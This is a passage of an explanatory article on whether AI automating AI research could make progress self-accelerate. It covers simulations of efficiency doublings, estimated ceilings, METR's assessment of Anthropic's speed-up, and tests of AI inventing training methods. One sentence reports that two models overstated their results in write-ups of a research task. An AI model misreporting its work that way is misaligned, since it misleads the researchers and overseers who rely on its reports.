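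If r starts at 0.6, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The second takes 13.1 days, the third 15.1 and the twelfth 66. The company still gets 12 doublings in the first year, which helps its research as much as running 4,000 times as many copies would. At the old pace it would have had four doublings, equivalent to running 16 times as many copies. Progress becomes slower than it was before automation only after about 15 months.

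| r at the start | Doublings after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Overall AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 years |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 9.0 | 19.5 | 35.5 | 4.4 years |
| 2.4 | 18.2 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 10.3 years |

In the last row's run, acceleration continues until the software doubles every five hours at the fastest point. No company could train and test a new system in that time, so the simulation stops being believable at such speeds. Davidson and Houlden's variant with retraining hardly changes the results, but it sets no minimum generation time either.

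### The results

| Overall AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round these figures to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and say that readers should take at most one digit seriously. For scale, the first version of ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, which wrote barely coherent text.

The 57% covers a different set of runs from the 58% in which r starts above 1, though the figures are similar. Three years of progress is 24 doublings, so a constant pace six times the old one is enough. If r starts at 0.9 and the initial speed-up is 16-fold, progress slows from the first day but still amounts to about three and a half years' worth in one year. With a twofold speed-up and r just above 1, progress accelerates but amounts to only about one year's worth in the same time.

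Ten years of progress in one year is much harder to reach. The limit has to be more than ten orders of magnitude away, which is true in 60% of the draws, and r has to stay high for most of that distance. One commenter changed these assumptions in the online version of the model. Without any limit, the chance rose to roughly 60%. With a limit but no decline in r until the software reached it, the chance was 33%, so the assumed decline, for which there is little evidence, nearly halves the chance.

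Another variant lets automation build up over five years instead of arriving in a day. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, while the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes. Most of the increase comes from changes to the inputs. This variant starts earlier, when fewer of the easy improvements have been made, so Davidson and Houlden give it a middle r of 1.7 and a limit three orders of magnitude further away.

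They conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a major change of paradigm. Fitting 30 years of progress into one year would take 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, far beyond even their highest limit. A new paradigm could make it possible if each doubling of compute suddenly added much more ability than it does now, but the simulation doesn't cover that case.

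### Guessing the distance to the limit

Davidson and Houlden estimate the maximum efficiency of AI software by guessing how much it could improve on the human brain, the only other system known to learn research skills. Nobody has derived this maximum from first principles.

A brain performs perhaps 10^15 calculations a second, or about 10^24 over 30 years (roughly 10^9 seconds). They suppose that training the first system to automate AI research fully will take 10^28 calculations, and that each calculation is as useful in the system as in an expert's brain. On these assumptions, the system learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. They call this a toy calculation and widen the estimate to between 100 and 1 million times.

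The second step goes beyond the brain:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Gains like those that separate the ablest people from the rest | 3 to 10 times |
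| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row is the best supported, and the others are closer to pure guesswork. Research on language models suggests training on about 20 tokens for each parameter. A brain has around 10^14 synapses but learns from only 10^9 data points, if each second of life counts as one. If brains followed the same rule as language models, a better balance would save about four and a half orders of magnitude. But brains may well not follow that rule, and counting one data point per second is arbitrary.

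The low guesses multiply to about four orders of magnitude and the high ones to 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some rows overlapped, so they cut it to 10. They then added the two to six orders of magnitude between the AI system and the brain, which gave their range of 6 to 16.

Other published ceilings rely on the same reasoning. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the ceiling at about 12 orders of magnitude, the middle of a range from 9 to 15. It assumes that training GPT-6, then unreleased, would take 10^29 calculations, five orders of magnitude more than human learning, and then adds Davidson and Houlden's estimate of four to ten orders. Because it uses their estimate, its agreement with them is not independent support.

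*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same 100,000-fold gap and puts the upper bound far beyond the brain without giving a number. Its estimate of how much of that distance a loop would cover is more cautious than Davidson and Houlden's. In its scenarios for the coming decade, training efficiency improves 1,000-fold without a software feedback loop and a billionfold with one, so the loop adds six orders of magnitude over ten years. Davidson and Houlden's middle run covers more than four in its first year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also notes that progress could stall well short of the upper bound. If it were equally likely to stall at any doubling, a loop would on average complete half of the possible doublings.

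Past efficiency gains are only weak evidence of how far progress could run. Davidson and Houlden know of no measured gain in training efficiency much larger than the hundredfold found for matching GPT-2, and even the disputed 3,360-fold total for 2012 to 2023 is under four orders of magnitude. But these figures measure the reduction in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The simulation's limits are on how much better a system could get with the same training compute, where there may be much more room for improvement. When a commenter pointed this out, Davidson agreed that it weakened the case against a high ceiling.

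### Are the ranges too narrow?

Several readers thought the simulation was far more precise than its evidence justified. One asked why better data could bring at most a 300-fold gain and better algorithms at most a 30-fold gain, when known physical laws would allow 3,000 or 3 million. Davidson accepted much of this criticism. He had interviewed people about ways to improve on the brain and asked them to guess the size of each gain, and he called the estimate for better algorithms especially ungrounded. He said he had probably understated the uncertainty, and that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely.

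He disagreed that the exercise was empty. Ten orders of magnitude is a lot for most technologies, r may already be below 1, and the gap between AI and human learning could have turned out much larger or smaller than it did. Someone with no firm view can learn something from each of these points.

Davidson also tested how much the ceiling matters by raising the top of the range from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude above the brain. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of 15 years in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%. The ceiling therefore matters much more to any forecast of an enormous explosion than to the forecast of a moderately large one.

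The range could also be too high. Davidson notes that even an r of 4 today would be poor evidence that r will still be above 1 many orders of magnitude later. Another commenter observed that much recent progress came from training models on more of the internet, and automated researchers can't find another source of data like it. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking on the subject. Automated researchers would have to produce new training data themselves, though they could tailor it much better to the skills they wanted to teach.

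### What is a doubling of efficiency worth?

Counting a smarter researcher as some number of extra copies is open to the same objection as Tadepalli's example of Alec Radford and the students. A commenter thought that after a few months the best AI researchers might make advances that no number of ordinary people could match. If so, no number of extra copies would be the right one.

Davidson replied that he converts gains in ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers in small steps rather than all at once. Suppose one step up in ability speeds up research as much as tripling the number of researchers, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The simulation assumes that each further step has the same effect. After many steps, the equivalent number of copies becomes absurdly large, but the simulation also assumes, just as unrealistically, that extra copies never stop helping. Davidson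 hopes the two errors roughly cancel out.

Much depends on how far each increase in effective compute speeds up research. Davidson calculated that, under his middle assumptions, research speeds up fourfold for every tenfold increase in effective compute. A cross-check based on a survey of how much more the best researchers achieve than typical ones gave only 2.2-fold. He took the discrepancy as a sign that he might have given too much weight to improvements in ability.

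A fourfold increase means that each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of copies, which is the factor of 2 used in the earlier adjustments to r. With a 2.2-fold increase, it is worth only about 1.1 doublings. Using 1.1 in the same adjustments lowers the middle estimate of r from 1.2 to about 0.7, and the typical loop would fade from the start. But 1.1 seems too low, because it would make a system trained with twice the effective compute barely more useful than adding a second copy of the old one.

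### Research taste in place of extra copies

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. It avoids the conversion into copies, which its developers consider an unnatural unit. The developers estimated how quickly AI systems would improve at research taste from how fast earlier systems had moved through the range of human ability on other measures.

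Their counterpart to r compares successive doublings of "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes research. If only research taste improved after full automation, with no extra hardware or coding ability, these doublings would speed up in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each would take 20% longer than the last.

In the Jones equation, each doubling of uplift takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the median case corresponds to an r of about 0.8. In 17% of the simulations, each doubling takes less than 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r above about 2. Davidson and Houlden's range gives a 58% chance that r starts above 1 and a 25% chance that it starts above 2.06. The AI Futures Model therefore assigns a lower probability to acceleration, though this conversion is approximate because the two models divide up research differently.

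In the AI Futures Model, the company keeps adding chips, so progress can go far even if the feedback loop fades. With the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives less than a year after coding is fully automated, and a 43% chance that it arrives less than three years after. Superintelligence here means a system that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far ahead of the best people as they are ahead of the median professional. The model also has a ceiling, but superintelligence is usually far enough below it that the ceiling makes little difference. Davidson and Houlden's figure for ten years of progress is sensitive to the limit because it covers a much larger total.

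Both groups have compared their results with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by some of the people behind the AI Futures Model. Davidson and Houlden very roughly estimate a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median forecast. The newer AI Futures Model gives a 38% chance of one at least that fast, but that figure assumes that hardware grows.

Neither comparison helps much in deciding which model is right. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for its sensitivity to a single input, the rate at which doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that input can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049, but it mainly affects when the loop starts. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, trusts the model even less on how far and how fast the loop would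 then run than he does on dates. He wrote at the end of 2025 that, at this stage, disputes over how to model the loop matter more than evidence about the inputs.

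## Do figures from inside AI companies show the loop at work?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In autumn 2026, METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, spent 11 weeks studying the question at Anthropic. The results leave little doubt that AI is making AI research faster. But these companies are also adding hardware and staff, so faster progress doesn't show that software gains could sustain the acceleration on fixed hardware.

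### What would count as evidence

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback into links and describe the strength of each by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses a similar chain with a separate step for hardware, because extra research labour may achieve little without more experiments. Combining the two gives four links. The numbers in this table are invented to show the method.

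| Link | Percentage rise from 1% more of the first |
|---|---|
| AI capability to research labour | 2 |
| Research labour to total research effort | 0.5 |
| Research effort to software efficiency | 1.2 |
| Software efficiency to AI capability | 0.8 |

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.96, which is below the threshold of 1 described earlier, so this loop would fade. If labour could replace experiments slightly better, raising the second number to 0.6, the product would be 1.15 and the loop would accelerate. The scale used for capability doesn't affect the product, because it appears once on each side of the chain and cancels out.

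Figures on AI use mostly concern the first of the loop's four links, from capability to labour. A company could have strong evidence for one link and still know little about the product of all four. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people define it so differently. Some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no people. By the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, whatever the product of the four links.

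The clearest test would be to hold a company's hardware and staff fixed and see whether each doubling of efficiency still came sooner than the last. A company with commercial rivals is unlikely to try this, so the evidence has to come from companies where hardware, staff and efficiency are all growing at once.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

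The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, like Ho and colleagues' scale, combines many benchmarks into one score. If the score rises twice as fast, effective compute doubles twice as often. The table combines figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

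| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests two reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Only the first reason would mean that the figure of 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration.

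In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, could explain the results from public models alone, with no other change in pace. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation harder to defend. However, the estimate compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it. A loop that sustains its own acceleration would keep getting faster during the second period, and one year of scores is very little data for detecting that.

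METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase in pace, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, although it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed more in late 2025.

Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

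Anthropic was more cautious in public, where its August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two and that the company considered a higher value plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 has attracted attention because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The exact factor matters much less for the feedback loop, because a company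 on either side of the threshold could have a loop that would fade or accelerate on fixed hardware.

### Why the share of code is a poor measure

The best-known automation figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

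The 80% is a share of lines of code, so it doesn't measure how much faster the company's research has become. The eightfold increase does measure a change in output, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the new code does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't necessarily advance Anthropic's research by four years of work.

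Writing code is also only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, tried to estimate how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's effective output more than doubles under every standard model he tried.

A simple example shows where a number of that size comes from. Suppose that code and all other work contribute equally to a researcher's output, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If the elasticity is 0.5, output still rises about 2.7 times, because researchers move much of the time they save on coding to their other work. Code quality matters more than the elasticity. If a new line is worth half as much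 as an old one, eight times the code counts as four times, and output only doubles.

Staff give higher estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The OpenAI figures described earlier, on coding models' share of research compute and the number of experiments, also measure activity rather than research output.

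A small trial tests the link from capability to labour more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

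The trial assigned models to participants at random, so it avoids the main problem with company trends, where models, staff and hardware all change together. But it covers only one task, which has a clear score. The 1.8 figure measures human working time on a task chosen to suit AI assistance, so it can't be compared directly with the 15% gain in total research output that Cunningham and colleagues set as a rough threshold for one new model.

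### How much extra labour would it take?

Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains why, if overall progress has doubled, research labour must have grown by much more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If each used to supply half of the growth, software's contribution has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old growth rate of effective compute, so software has to improve three times as fast as before. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

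Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, tripling software progress takes nine times the labour, unless the company also runs more experiments than it would have on its old trend. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, and estimates a range of four to nine times the labour.

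Rising difficulty pushes the number up further, because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner and a company then needs ever more labour just to keep the new pace. In the Jones equation, software can keep improving three times as fast only if research effort also grows three times as fast. A company whose effort used to double every year would then need an eightfold increase every year. Hiring people can't provide that, so AI's contribution has to keep growing. Cotra roughly guesses that AI now has the same effect as making every Anthropic researcher think and work ten times faster. Staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from internal models.

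If this is right, the first link is very strong, and better models might increase the speed-up. Cotra points out that simply extrapolating such compounding growth leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic has described one bottleneck, which is that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. That could be temporary, because Claude already reviews every proposed change before it is added.

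### Was it labour or hardware?

Cotra's calculation assumes that hardware for experiments followed its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), the economist behind the task model described earlier, doubts this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers more productive, each unit of research compute becomes more valuable, because there are more good ideas to test. Anthropic would then have a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

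METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the speed-up, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a company can give more chips to experiments without making its training runs grow faster. The table shows how much this could change the labour needed to double overall progress. Its figures use Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, and they leave out rising difficulty.

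| Software's share of earlier progress | Software must improve | Labour needed if research compute stayed on trend | Labour needed if research compute rose as much as labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 times as fast | 9 times as much | 3 times as much |
| Two-thirds | 2.5 times as fast | 6.3 times as much | 2.5 times as much |

The lower numbers are close to the 2.8-fold gain calculated above from the volume of code, while the higher ones are closer to what staff report. This only weakly supports Tadepalli, because the code figures are from the second quarter of 2026 and newer models have probably increased the gain since then.

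The two explanations imply very different outcomes on fixed hardware. If labour and research compute each rose threefold above trend, and software used to supply half of overall progress, the same labour without the extra compute would have made software progress only 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Tadepalli uses a model that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. With those weights and no growth in hardware, the loop accelerates only if the return to labour and compute together is above about 1.8. The estimate described earlier, from OpenAI's staff and compute, was 0.96.

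Davidson interprets the same assessment more favourably. He takes the doubling as evidence against the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument described earlier, since in his account labour had accelerated and compute had not. If he is right about compute, the formula from the discussion of experiments supports his conclusion. With equal weights, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 would limit research effort to twice its trend, but a doubling of overall progress seems to require a 2.5- to 3-fold increase. An elasticity of 0.7 would still be possible, because its limit is five times the trend. But if research compute also accelerated, as Tadepalli suspects, the doubling doesn't rule out even an elasticity of 0.5.

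Davidson now expects full automation much sooner, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. His view on whether progress would then keep accelerating on fixed hardware has changed only moderately. He thinks gains in capability increase research labour much more than he had believed, but he has changed his mind less about the other links in the loop, because a shortage of experiments could still slow progress later and some improvements may appear only in ever-larger training runs.

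He also points out that the assessment is still relevant even if AI wasn't the main cause. In that case, if research effort grew no faster, each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected, for example because developers had found better ways to train reasoning models. That would raise the estimate of how strongly effort improves efficiency. The argument is weaker if extra research compute was the cause, because effort then did grow faster. One year of easy gains is also weak evidence of how long the gains will last.

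### Can AI invent new methods?

Most of the evidence for a speed-up comes from tasks with a clear measure of success, and on these AI can already be far better than people. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

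Inventing a training method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to find an improvement as good as one from a recent research paper they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. The write-ups from both models overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already learned about the method in training, so their task was easier than inventing it.

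Fable 5 also nearly halved the working time in METR's trial. The two results are compatible, because a system can save a researcher hours on a defined problem and still be unable to find a new method alone. They suggest that AI labour can grow very quickly in some parts of research while people remain essential in others. In that case, the capability condition described earlier, that AI must keep taking over human-only work fast enough, matters as much as efficiency.

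The comparison with a published method sets a high bar because successful ideas are more likely to become papers, so a typical human attempt might also fall well short of the chosen method's gain. Anthropic compared agents with two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. People wrote the scoring system, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. After about a week of work, the researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

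Tasks with a scoring system still leave out much of what makes research difficult. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evaluations cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. In a July 2026 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results.

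Anthropic replies that breakthroughs are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. On that view, AI could greatly speed up research without ever developing good judgement about what to study. This seems plausible for the next few cycles of the loop but less convincing over many orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, because the largest gain in the historical estimates came from replacing one model design with another.

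Judgement may be improving as well. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. An AI judge that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. To be relied on, a model would therefore also need to recognise when a researcher is wrong, which the test didn't measure.

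### What companies could publish

Several of these disagreements persist because companies haven't published ordinary facts about their research. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like companies to release, and two of these researchers consider the documents published with Mythos and GPT-5.6 useful starts. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular reporting on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic published its own figures and plans to have independent evaluators check them.

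The division of compute is the most useful of these for studying the loop. If Anthropic reported how much compute it used for experiments in each quarter since early 2024, outsiders could see whether growth in research hardware sped up along with growth in AI labour, and Tadepalli's objection would be much easier to judge. The share of research that AI performs is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly close by the end of that year. Even if that forecast is right about when the loop could close, it doesn't include an estimate of r.

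METR could learn more about the loop by repeating its trial with each new model and randomly assigning compute budgets, as described earlier. The tasks would need to get harder as the models improved, and ideally some would require participants to decide what was worth trying.
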